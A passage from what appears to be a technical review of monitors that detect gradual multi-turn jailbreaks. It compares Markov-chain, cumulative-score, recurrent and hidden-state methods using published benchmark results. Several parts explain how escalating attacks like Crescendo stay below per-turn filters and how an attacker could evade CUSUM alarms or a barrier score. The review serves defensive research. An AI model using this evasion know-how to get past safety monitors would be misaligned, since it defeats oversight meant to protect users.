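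The researchers estimated p and q from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. At turn 10, the prediction was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy had fallen by about ten points at its lowest. A misuse monitor has a harder task because it must classify each conversation, and a chain can predict that 12% of conversations will turn unsafe without identifying which ones.

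Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, connected such chains to hidden states. They studied three behaviors: refusals, false answers and sycophancy (going along with what the user believes). For each behavior, they added the probability that it appears again if it appeared in the previous turn to the probability that it stays absent if it was absent. If the previous turn has no influence, the sum is 1. For refusals it averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets. The models refused again about 90% of the time after refusing, and answered again about 70% of the time after answering.

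The researchers also recorded the hidden state at the first token of each answer, and measured the angle between the average hidden states with and without the behavior. The behavior was more persistent in models and datasets with a larger angle, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This is encouraging for discrete-state models, because it suggests that a state defined by what the model does in a turn can correspond to a distinct region of its hidden states.

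However, much of the persistence may come from the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory would refuse several similar requests in a row. When they compared one model's answers to the same questions after different previous states, the sums for refusals were only about 1.17 and 1.05. They labelled the states from the text instead of clustering hidden states, and did not test escalation toward misuse.

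Another problem is that conversations can skip the intermediate state. *TAF-MED* sorts replies into safe, leaky (an intermediate category) and unsafe, and reports 1,789 conversations that began with a safe reply and later had an unsafe one. The unsafe reply came at the second turn in 1,565 of these and after two safe replies in another 131. Only 93, or 5%, passed through a leaky reply first, so a chain whose states came from the replies alone would have had a warning state to act on only in those. These conversations had only three turns, and longer ones may escalate more gradually. But the four-state example depends on users passing through D, so an operator would have to check how often they do.

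Forecasting also does not require discrete states. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, describe a system that computes a continuous vector from the conversation's text at every turn. It uses the sequence of vectors to estimate the probability that the first unsafe turn will come one turn later, two turns later and so on. It predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. If a network can learn to forecast this way, the main remaining reason to prefer a finite chain is that people can read it.

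### Finding states by clustering utterances

An operator could write the states by hand, as in ProbGuard, or have people label turns by phase. Researchers who study dialogue flow have instead derived the states from data.

Ben Ammar and Bennani (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems*, embedded each utterance and grouped the embeddings with k-means. They used a language model to name each cluster after the speaker's intent, based on the utterances closest to the cluster's centre. They then counted the moves between clusters to build a Markov chain of named intents, which looks much like the readable table an operator would want.

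The full chain had too many arrows to read, so Ben Ammar and Bennani simplified it. They removed rare moves and moves from a cluster to itself, kept only the strongest arrows into each cluster, broke every loop at its weakest arrow, and reconnected any parts that had become disconnected. On a set of customer-service conversations, this produced a clear tree, but on average only 17% of a conversation's moves followed the remaining arrows. Removing only the rare moves raised that figure to 52% but left 16 loops in the diagram.

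This simplification would remove moves that a misuse monitor needs. In the four-state example, breaking the loops would delete the moves from O to S and from S to D, because they are less probable than the moves back. The diagram would then show no route from an ordinary turn to an unsafe one. Filtering out rare moves carries a similar risk, because the first step toward misuse is rare in ordinary traffic. An operator should keep the whole table for forecasting and use the simplified diagram only as an illustration.

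Ben Ammar and Bennani measured how readable the graph was, how closely utterances matched their clusters, and how many of the real moves the graph contained. They did not study misuse or test whether the chain predicts anything. Because they embedded each utterance separately, a monitor built from their clusters would share the weakness of a per-turn filter.

### Finding states with a hidden Markov model

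A hidden Markov model is better suited to phases that last several turns, because it infers the state from the whole sequence of observations so far. Ragu and Jonelagadda tested their "sticky" variant, which is biased toward staying in the same state. Only 6% of its phases lasted a single utterance, compared with 56% for the standard model. Its phases also agreed better with the reference labels, scoring 0.431 compared with 0.229 for the standard model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

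The researchers then gave a language model a summary of the current phase and asked it to write the clinician's next reply. Average ratings did not change significantly, but in the 28 consultations where the phase had recently changed, a judging model chose the replies written with the summary 71% of the time. Neither these tests nor the dialogue-flow study concerned misuse.

Stickiness would reduce false alarms in a misuse monitor, but it would also delay real ones. In the earlier example with the states Ordinary and Steering, the probability of Steering reached 78% after three raised filter scores in a row. Suppose instead that one conversation in a hundred starts in Steering, that an Ordinary conversation switches with probability 0.01 per turn, and that a Steering conversation stays in Steering with probability 0.98. After three raised scores the probability is then 45%. A fourth raises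 it to 77%, but the user could get the harmful answer during that extra turn.

An operator can check the chain before relying on it, however the states were obtained. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to the recorded steps of AI agents, with separate final states for success and failure. It fits each chain on half of the runs and compares its predictions with the other half. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted share of successes by a given step was off by at most 0.053. The method also fits a second chain that looks two steps back, and keeps the simpler one unless the longer memory improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. In the four-state example, the simpler chain has 9 free probabilities and the longer one has 27, so an operator would need much more data to benefit from the longer memory. Both checks would work on conversations, although the study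 applied them only to agents.

### The missing test on gradual escalation

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) come closest to the required test in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They embed the whole dialogue so far at each turn, so every state reflects the history, and use k-means to sort the embeddings of 500 harmless conversations into four clusters. They then estimate the probability that a conversation stays safe for one more turn, within each cluster and during each move between clusters, when an attacker may slightly alter the user's messages. Multiplying these probabilities along the worst possible route gives a lower bound on the chance that the model stays safe for a given number of turns.

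For example, suppose that in a 20-turn conversation, 17 turns stay within a cluster, with a probability of 0.98 each, and three move between clusters, with a probability of 0.7 each. The bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. Assuming a worst-case probability of 0.9 for every turn would give only 0.12, so grouping the dialogue into states doubles the bound here.

Liu and colleagues tested the bounds against attacks that escalate gradually:

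| Model | Turns | Lower bound | Share of conversations that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 0.02 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 62% |

Every model stayed safe more often than its bound required, but a bound of 0.02 is easy to meet. The formal guarantee covers only changes of up to five characters in a message, not gradual escalation. Using more states did not improve the bound. For Llama 2 over five turns, it fell from 0.39 with two clusters to 0.36 with four and 0.25 with eight.

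The method audits a model before release and takes about two and a half hours for a small open model. It raises no alarms during a conversation, so the study gives no false positive rate or detection lead. The clusters come from harmless conversations and may not cover the states that an attacker reaches. Liu and colleagues do not claim that a person could interpret the clusters, so the method loses the main advantage of a finite chain, its interpretability.

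No published study appears to have clustered a language model's hidden states once per turn and tested the resulting chain on gradual escalation. This is the main gap in the case for discrete states. Wei and colleagues cluster hidden states, but each step in their chain is a token, not a turn. Simhi and colleagues read a hidden state once per answer but define their Markov states from the text. Liu and colleagues cluster whole dialogues, using text embeddings rather than hidden states.

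The missing experiment would need an ordinary amount of data. Eight clusters allow 64 possible moves, and 1,000 ten-turn conversations would contain 9,000 moves, an average of about 140 of each. The moves that matter most would be much rarer than average, so the researchers would have to oversample escalating conversations and then correct for their true frequency.

A harder problem is that k-means might group the turns by subject instead of risk, because the subject probably changes more from turn to turn than anything else in the hidden states. Naming the clusters would require labelled conversations. Even in the artificial language that X used, matching clusters to the true states required labels. The experiment would also have to compare the Markov model with a simple classifier applied to the same hidden state at each turn. The hidden state already depends on the whole history, so the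 classifier might detect gradual escalation without the Markov model's states and transitions.

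## The case for a running score instead of discrete states

Sorting turns into states discards the differences within each state. Suppose a monitor labels a turn Ordinary below a risk score of 0.3, Borderline from 0.3 to 0.6, and Harmful above 0.6. A conversation that climbs from 0.31 to 0.59 over six turns stays in Borderline throughout, so a Markov chain makes the same forecast after every turn. A conversation that wavers between 0.29 and 0.31 keeps changing state even though its score barely changes. A monitor can instead keep a number or a vector and adjust it a little at every turn.

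A running score can also account for repeated returns to Borderline by rising each time, whereas the earlier Markov chain needed extra states to count them. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) finds that many multi-turn failures come from the way the context develops, not from weaknesses to single prompts. This is a reason to track the conversation, but it doesn't favour numbers over states. The developers of SafeDream, DeepContext and the two similar systems discussed here did not test them against a finite-state model with the same evidence. A running score rounded to a few levels is itself a finite-state machine, and nobody has measured how much accuracy the rounding would lose.

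### The cumulative sum rule

The simplest running score is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring industrial production:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + evidence − baseline)

G starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. The evidence can be any number that tends to be higher in attacks, such as a filter's score or the distance the trajectory has moved since the last turn. Yan and colleagues use the log-odds of a risk score r, ln(r / (1 − r)). On this scale, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as large as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

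In an example with invented numbers, the baseline is −1.39 (the log-odds of a score of 0.2) and the alarm threshold is 3. At turn 4 of the drifting conversation, the score is 0.4, which has log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.98, and adding the previous total of 0.54 gives a new total of 1.52.

| Turn | Drifting: score | Change | G | Harmless: score | Change | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
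| 1 | 0.10 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | +1.19 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.54 | 0.54 | 0.10 | −0.81 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +0.98 | 1.52 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.40 | +0.98 | 2.50 | 0.40 | +0.98 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.45 | +1.19 | 3.69 | 0.10 | −0.81 | 0.55 |

The highest score in both conversations is 0.45, so a per-turn filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass both. CUSUM raises an alarm only in the drifting conversation, at turn 6. It also reacts to a single blatant turn, since a score of 0.95 adds 4.33 to the running sum.

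The floor at zero prevents low-scoring turns from offsetting later suspicious ones. Without it, twenty opening turns at 0.1 would lower G to −16.2, and the user could then send sixteen turns at 0.45 before the seventeenth triggered an alarm. But an attacker can still delay or avoid the alarm by spacing out the suspicious turns. If every turn at 0.4 is followed by one at 0.1, G gains only 0.17 per pair, and the alarm comes at turn 25. If two turns at 0.1 follow each suspicious one, G returns to zero every time and never triggers the alarm.

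Yan and colleagues describe their baseline as the average evidence in harmless conversations. Increases and decreases in a harmless conversation then cancel out on average, but the floor cuts off some of the decreases, so G tends to rise. If the evidence varies independently from turn to turn and is normally distributed around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1, G reaches 3 after about 17 harmless turns on average. Raising the baseline by 0.5 extends this to about 118 turns but slows detection. Conversations in the main SafeDream benchmark average about five turns, so testing on it would hardly reveal this rise.

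Yan and colleagues call CUSUM provably optimal, citing George Moustakides's 1986 theorem. The theorem shows that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. But turns in a conversation depend on each other, and an attacker can change behavior in response to the monitor. The theorem is a good reason to try CUSUM on conversations, though it doesn't guarantee that CUSUM is optimal for them.

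### How SafeDream predicts and accumulates risk

SafeDream reads the chat model's hidden state after each user message, before the model replies. It measures the hidden state's position along five directions that earlier research linked to refusal. Moving the hidden state along one of these directions makes the model more or less likely to refuse. A small trained component extracts another 64 numbers from the same hidden state, and the 69 numbers form the "safety state". A two-layer network turns the safety state into a risk score between 0 and 1, and CUSUM accumulates the scores.

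A separate transformer with 1.2 million parameters learns to predict the next safety state from the earlier ones and the user's messages. SafeDream uses it when G is high but still below the alarm threshold. It simulates eight futures in which the user sends messages drawn at random from recorded attacks, and eight with messages from harmless conversations. Each future lasts three turns. SafeDream continues the CUSUM through every future and compares the two averages:

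vulnerability = average final G in attack futures − average final G in harmless futures

In the worked example, suppose simulation starts at G = 1.5. The drifting conversation has reached 1.52 at turn 4. If the attack futures end at 6.0 on average and the harmless ones at 1.0, the vulnerability is 5.0. With a limit of 4.0, SafeDream would raise the alarm at turn 4 instead of turn 6. The simulation adds less than 100 milliseconds because it works on the 69 numbers without generating text.

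The simulated messages come from the same two collections for every user, so the comparison estimates how easily an attack by this user would succeed, not how likely the user is to attack. A nurse asking about overdoses could make the model just as vulnerable as an attacker could. The only evidence about the user's own behavior is that G was already high enough to start the simulation.

### SafeDream's results

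Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of multi-turn attacks. XGuard-Train has about 30,000 conversations in 13 risk categories, SafeDialBench has 4,000 with seven attack strategies in two languages, and SafeMTData has 1,700 that average 8.7 turns. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation of similar length on the same topic, so that a detector could not identify attacks by topic alone. The table includes all five per-turn guardrails in the comparison and TARS, the strongest of three methods that retrain the chat model, whose refusals count as alarms.

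| Monitor | AUROC, XGuard-Train | False positive rate, XGuard-Train | Lead, XGuard-Train | Lead, SafeDialBench | Lead, SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.650 | 22.4% | −0.53 | −0.89 | −0.68 |
| R2-Guard | 0.688 | 18.8% | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| BingoGuard | 0.752 | 17.6% | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.726 | 14.7% | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| SelfDefend | 0.818 | 22.0% | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.35 |
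| TARS | 0.895 | 5.9% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| SafeDream | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

SafeDream's AUROC was 0.912 on SafeDialBench and 0.915 on SafeMTData. On all three benchmarks, its alarm came on average more than a turn before the first harmful reply, while every per-turn guardrail's alarm came on average after that reply.

Part of this gap comes from the setup. The guardrails ran with their default thresholds, while SafeDream learned from four fifths of each benchmark and was tested on the rest. WildGuard classified the replies, so it could raise an alarm before the first harmful reply only by flagging a reply labeled safe. TARS is a fairer comparison, and SafeDream's advantage over it is larger in lead than in AUROC.

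The lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. Three classifiers labelled the replies, and the main results use the first reply that at least two of them flagged. If one flag is enough, the first harmful reply comes about 2.6 turns earlier and SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train falls to −1.53 turns, which means its alarm comes after that reply on average. SafeDream still ranks first in the comparison, but an operator who wants to catch partial help would get much less warning than in the main results.

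Yan and colleagues then removed one component at a time, on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| No CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| No simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| No safety directions | 78.8% | 15.5% | 0.33 |
| No prediction of the next state | 83.0% | 9.8% | 0.30 |

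Without CUSUM, SafeDream caught more attacks and caught them sooner, but it flagged almost twice as many harmless conversations. The running score was useful here because it reduced false alarms by delaying alerts until more evidence had accumulated. This differs from the usual argument that accumulation reveals attacks too faint to detect in any single turn.

The row without simulated futures is hard to interpret. Under SafeDream's decision rule, simulation can only add alarms, so switching it off should lower the false positive rate or leave it unchanged, but the rate rose from 7.9% to 10.2%. Training also uses simulated futures to teach the risk network to separate attacks from harmless conversations, so the benefit may come partly from that training rather than from looking ahead during a conversation.

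In another test, shuffling the turns lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that processed each turn separately scored only 0.517. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the course of a conversation matters more than any single turn. The version without next-state prediction, which the paper describes as reduced to single-turn classification, caught 83.0% of attacks with a false positive rate of 9.8%. That is far better than guessing, so the near-chance score of 0.517 probably reflects something particular to the test that produced it. Shuffling also gives the network sequences unlike any in its training data, which would lower its accuracy even if order carried little information.

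All these results come from one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. An operator of another model would have to find that model's safety directions and retrain the predictor.

### A recurrent memory of the user's messages

DeepContext keeps a much larger running state than CUSUM and needs no access to the chat model. A text encoder turns each user message into a vector, giving more weight to words that matter for safety. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then updates the state.

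At every turn, the network computes a candidate state from the new message and the old state. A "reset gate" controls how much of the old state enters this calculation. An "update gate", with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, controls the mixture:

new state = (1 − gate) × old state + gate × candidate

If the gate stays at 0.1, 12% of an old value remains after twenty turns, compared with 82% if it stays at 0.01. The network learns how far to open the gates for each message, so it could in principle keep a trace of a suspicious message through a long harmless stretch. CUSUM cannot, because it subtracts the same baseline whatever came before. The final classifier receives both the state and the latest message's vector, so a blatant request can trigger an alarm without first passing through the state.

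Albrethsen and colleagues at the security vendor Highflame trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
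|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 3.5% | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.09 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B version | 0.51 | 36% | 1.8% | 3.12 | 64 ms |

DeepContext caught many more attacks than Granite Guardian at nearly the same false positive rate. The average turn of detection is less informative because it only includes attacks the monitor caught. Qwen3Guard had the earliest average, but it missed almost two thirds of the attacks. The study also did not label the first harmful reply in each conversation, so it doesn't show how many turns before that reply a monitor detected the attack.

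Rereading the whole conversation did not help the guard models. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.42 with the full text and 0.51 with the last five turns, while Qwen3Guard scored the same with both. GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, scored 0.58 with the full text and 0.65 with the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues argue that harmless text dilutes the signal and that a trained memory avoids this. The models' training data could equally explain the result, since Zscaler's hierarchical detector was trained on whole conversations and used them well.

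Two features of the test favour DeepContext. Some of the test attacks come from collections that also supplied training data, although the system had not seen the individual conversations. The attacks are also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four. A recurrent network can easily learn to count turns, and the study did not compare conversations of equal length. The company was evaluating its own system, so a test by outsiders on equal-length conversations would be stronger evidence than another benchmark from the same team.

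### Naming what accumulates

DeepContext's state is thousands of unlabeled numbers, so an auditor cannot tell why it raised an alarm. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) propose a score with three named parts. They call the problem of gradual drift Conversational Risk Accumulation.

- Drift is the distance between the embedding of the user's stated aim and the embedding of a summary of the conversation so far.
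- Disclosure measures how much the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight on confidential details. The formula squares the share of a profile that the model has revealed, so half a profile counts as a quarter.
- Softening measures how quickly refusals and hedged answers become rarer over the last six turns.

After rescaling each part to lie between 0 and 1, the default formula is

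score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × softening

and a score of 0.45 triggers a warning. With drift at 0.4, disclosure at 0.3 and softening at 0.8, the score is 0.435. If disclosure rises to 0.35, the score reaches 0.4575 and the system warns the operator, who can see that the latest disclosures made the difference. This offers some of the readability that makes finite-state models attractive, without rounding anything into states.

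The formula performed badly on the researchers' own benchmark. They generated 600 attacks of eight turns each and paired them with 600 harmless conversations of the same length on similar subjects. On the 240 test conversations, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598. A small recurrent network that received the three parts and five other measurements per turn reached 0.993. Results by type of attack show where the formula failed:

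| Method | Request split into pieces | Refusals worn down | Personal details collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Recurrent network | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Recurrent network, tested on a type left out of training | 0.447 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The harmless conversations in the last column concern historical figures such as Marie Curie. The name-recognition software found more names in them than in the attacks, which target fictional people. As a result, the disclosure score ranked many harmless conversations above the attacks, which shows that a clearly named variable may not measure what its name suggests.

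The recurrent network also relied on details of its training data. Rewording the generated conversations lowered its AUROC from 0.993 to 0.829. A variant that learned to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded conversations. On attack types left out of training, the original network did well only when the user wore down refusals. It ranked every attack that collected personal details below every harmless conversation, which gave an AUROC of zero.

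Setting an alarm threshold was just as difficult. On an expanded benchmark with five types of attack, the variant used a threshold of 0.476, which flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a separate sample. Mishra and colleagues recommend using those chats to set the threshold instead, which gives 0.492 and no false alarms. A difference of 0.016 cannot be a reliable safety margin for other traffic. They also report that recall rose from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold, but raising the threshold cannot increase recall on the same set of attacks.

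On 750 attacks written by people, a network trained only on generated conversations had an AUROC of 0.919. But with the threshold carried over from its training benchmark, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. A small version of Qwen3Guard that read the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.997 on the same data, whereas a larger Qwen3Guard missed most attacks in the DeepContext test. Neither result settles whether running scores are better than rereading the conversation, because the ranking appears to depend on the test.

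### A barrier around safe conversations

Control engineers treat a car heading for a wall as unsafe once braking can no longer stop it in time, even if it is still some distance away. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) apply the same idea to conversations in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. They call a conversation safe only if no plausible next message could make the model give a harmful reply, and if this would still be true after any such message.

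Their system embeds each user message and updates a state of 768 numbers from the previous state and the new message. It learns the update by predicting the embedding of the model's reply. A second network predicts how a judge would grade the reply from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as harmful. From the old state x and the new message u, it computes

h(x, u) = probability of grade 5 − probability of the likeliest safe grade

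The system blocks the message if h plus a safety margin is zero or more. The barrier is based on the highest value of h over all plausible next messages. If this maximum plus the margin is negative now and would still be negative after the worst message, a theorem guarantees that the conversation stays safe.

The guarantee holds only if the networks describe the chat model correctly and the monitor can find the worst plausible message. Nobody can list all plausible messages, so during training the researchers treat the recorded attack messages as the worst ones. In use, the system checks only the message the user has sent. It is therefore a recurrent classifier with a threshold, and any evidence that it works must come from the tests rather than the theorem.

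The researchers trained it on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then used it to protect newer models. The table gives the share of harmful aims each attack achieved and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that were refused.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 with barrier | 4.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
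| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with barrier | 11.0% | 30.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The barrier transferred to models it was not trained on, but it helped least on Claude against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. It also blocks harmless questions, and how many depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.001, GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. Blocked questions counted as wrong, so the barrier blocked about 28% of the questions GPT-4o would have answered correctly. With no margin, the score was 85.1%, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 26.0% at the 0.001 margin and 56.5% without the barrier. The researchers recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise.

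Since h can range from −1 to 1, a margin of 0.001 should barely matter if risk rises gradually. In one printed attack, h runs through −0.557, −0.623, −0.001, −0.001 and −0.217 before it reaches 0.0002 at the harmful turn. It jumps close to the threshold at turn 3, falls back at turn 5 and then barely crosses. A single example can't refute gradual accumulation, but this score moves more in jumps than gradually.

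The researchers also tested an attacker that used the barrier's own score. It generated three versions of each message and sent the one with the highest h. Attack success with the barrier in place barely changed, from 43.0% to 43.5%. However, this test is little evidence about evasion, because an attacker trying to evade the barrier would choose the version with the lowest h.

*TRACE* tests the barrier independently, although it also promotes a competing defence. It applied the barrier to Llama 3.1 8B and ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack. The average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the results varied widely by attack. ActorAttack fell from 45.0% to 7.5% and ICON from 86.7% to 7.5%, while X-Teaming fell only from 90.8% to 85.8% and Chain-of-Attacks from 98.3% to 87.4%. Whether the barrier was trained on an attack doesn't fully explain the differences, because ICON was not in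 its training data either. The rereading defence in *TRACE* lowered the average to 14.5%.

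## Does the model's internal state show gradual escalation?

A monitor of hidden states, whether it uses clustering, a Markov chain or a running score, can detect gradual escalation only if those states differ between escalating and harmless conversations. SafeDream's early alarms suggest that they do, but ReGA missed most disguised prompts, and studies of hidden states during attacks have reached conflicting conclusions.

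### A harmful reply in the harmless region

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studies Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous questions and builds on the model's own replies. The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a version of it with "circuit breakers". This defence retrains a model so that its hidden states on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones, which disrupts harmful replies.

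The researchers first automated Crescendo for ten harmful aims, with 20 attacks per aim on each model. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the model protected by circuit breakers. The reported average success rate against circuit breakers was only 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the defence had not seen in training. The two tests used different aims and judges, and Crescendo's success rate against the protected model ranged from 7.1% for one aim to 94.4% for another. Even so, the gap suggests that a defence trained on single-turn examples transfers badly to gradual escalation.

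To find out why, the team carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the hidden states. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. Each example was the hidden state at one token of a reply. The probes classified 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the protected one. Accuracy on new replies would probably be lower, because the team split the data by token and parts of the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets.

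The main experiment kept the final harmful reply fixed and changed only how much of the conversation came before it. For a conversation of n turns, the model read

x_k = turn n−k+1, ..., turn n

With k = 1, the input contained only the last message and the reply. With k = 2, it also included the turn before, and so on up to the full conversation. The reply stayed the same, so any difference in its hidden states had to come from the history.

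The share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as k rose, usually most sharply from one turn to two. One conversation, about firearms, did not show this sharp drop, perhaps because the training data lacked similar examples. With the full history, the probe classified only a small share of each reply as harmful. The share rose considerably when the researchers replaced the history with a blunt request for the same content. They suggest that no message in a Crescendo attack supplies an explicitly harmful context, so the model stays in a harmless region from turn to turn and nothing triggers a refusal.

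Two further tests were meant to identify which part of the history was responsible. Joining all earlier turns into one user message gave nearly identical results, so the markers that show who is speaking hardly matter. Preventing the model from using its earlier replies when generating the final one raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

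Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure something other than harmfulness. It may, for example, have learned to recognise harmful requests, because every harmful reply in its training data followed one. An innocuous conversation history would then lower the probe's score even if the model still represented the reply as harmful. The study also included no harmless multi-turn conversations, so it cannot show whether a monitor could tell them from harmful ones.

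Varying k also doesn't show how a conversation develops over time. A monitor processes replies in order, whereas this experiment uses only the last reply, with earlier turns added before it. Successive replies might still move steadily toward the harmful region without reaching it.

### Movement while the model writes

*TrajGuard* also found that the hidden states for disguised harmful prompts lie close to those for harmless ones, but move toward the harmful region as the model writes its reply. On average, Llama 2 took more than 37 tokens to cross the alarm threshold, while Vicuna crossed it almost immediately.

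To define the regions, the researchers recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions at eight layers. They reduced each vector to 64 numbers and calculated the centre and spread of each group. At each token of a new reply, the system computes

r = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the harmful centre

The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which give more weight to differences in directions where the group varies little. A higher r means the hidden state is relatively closer to the harmful centre.

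Single tokens are noisy, so the system averages r over a window of eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It blends the result a_t with the previous score:

p_t = 0.2 × a_t + 0.8 × p_(t−1)

If p stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply and asks a language model, by default the protected model itself, whether the prompt and partial reply are unsafe. The system ends the reply if the verdict is "unsafe" and resets p to zero if it is "safe".

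Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. The score then runs through 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 (just below the threshold), 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40, so the system calls the judge at the seventh token, the third in a row above the threshold. If a falls back to 0 after two tokens, the score peaks at 0.18 and the system doesn't call the judge. Removing the persistence rule, so that one token above the threshold was enough, cut attack success on Vicuna from 5% to 2%, but the system then added 8.9 percentage points to the false positive rate, up from 1.5.

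The researchers tested the system with 12 attacks and 100 harmful aims. Averaged over four models, it stopped 95% of attacks. The table gives the share that succeeded, with Qwen3Guard, which here read only the prompt, for comparison:

| Model | All attacks, no defence | All attacks, Qwen3Guard | All attacks, *TrajGuard* | ActorAttack, no defence | ActorAttack, Qwen3Guard | ActorAttack, *TrajGuard* |
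|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% | 68% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% | 82% | 21% | 14% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% | 85% | 21% | 7% |

The average success rate on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was also 5%. Overall, the system was only slightly better than a text classifier that never saw the reply, but it was distinctly better against ActorAttack, the one clearly multi-turn attack in the test. That is encouraging because the regions came from single instructions. But ActorAttack approaches its aim indirectly, through people and things connected with it, and the test did not include Crescendo.

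The paper's summary reports a false positive rate below 1.5%, which is the increase in refusals over the undefended model. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 37% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The system raised that by 1.5 percentage points and refused none of 200 ordinary instructions.

Much of this precision comes from the judge. Without it, the false positive rate rose by 18.4 points. The hidden-state score triggered the judge 0.47 times per XSTest question, compared with 0.06 times per ordinary instruction, so it responds to sensitive subjects as well as to harm. Another version ignored hidden states and had the judge check the reply every 40 tokens. Its false positive rate matched the full system's, but the delay per reply rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The researchers did not report how many attacks this version stopped. Their results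 therefore support using hidden states to decide when to call a judge, since this shortens the delay, but do not show that hidden states reveal attacks that regular checks would miss.

The system also follows only one reply at a time. For most attacks, it intervened 18 to 33 tokens into the reply, so the detection lead would be zero turns.

Both studies fitted their regions to single-turn examples and then read hidden states during harmful replies, yet they got opposite results. The attacks may explain this, since most of the 12 put the whole harmful request into one prompt, however disguised, while Crescendo may never state it. The scoring may also explain it, since the probe classifies each token separately, while the distance score adds up small shifts and compares the total with a threshold set from harmless replies. Running the distance score on the five Crescendo conversations would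 show which explanation is right.

### Signals before the reply

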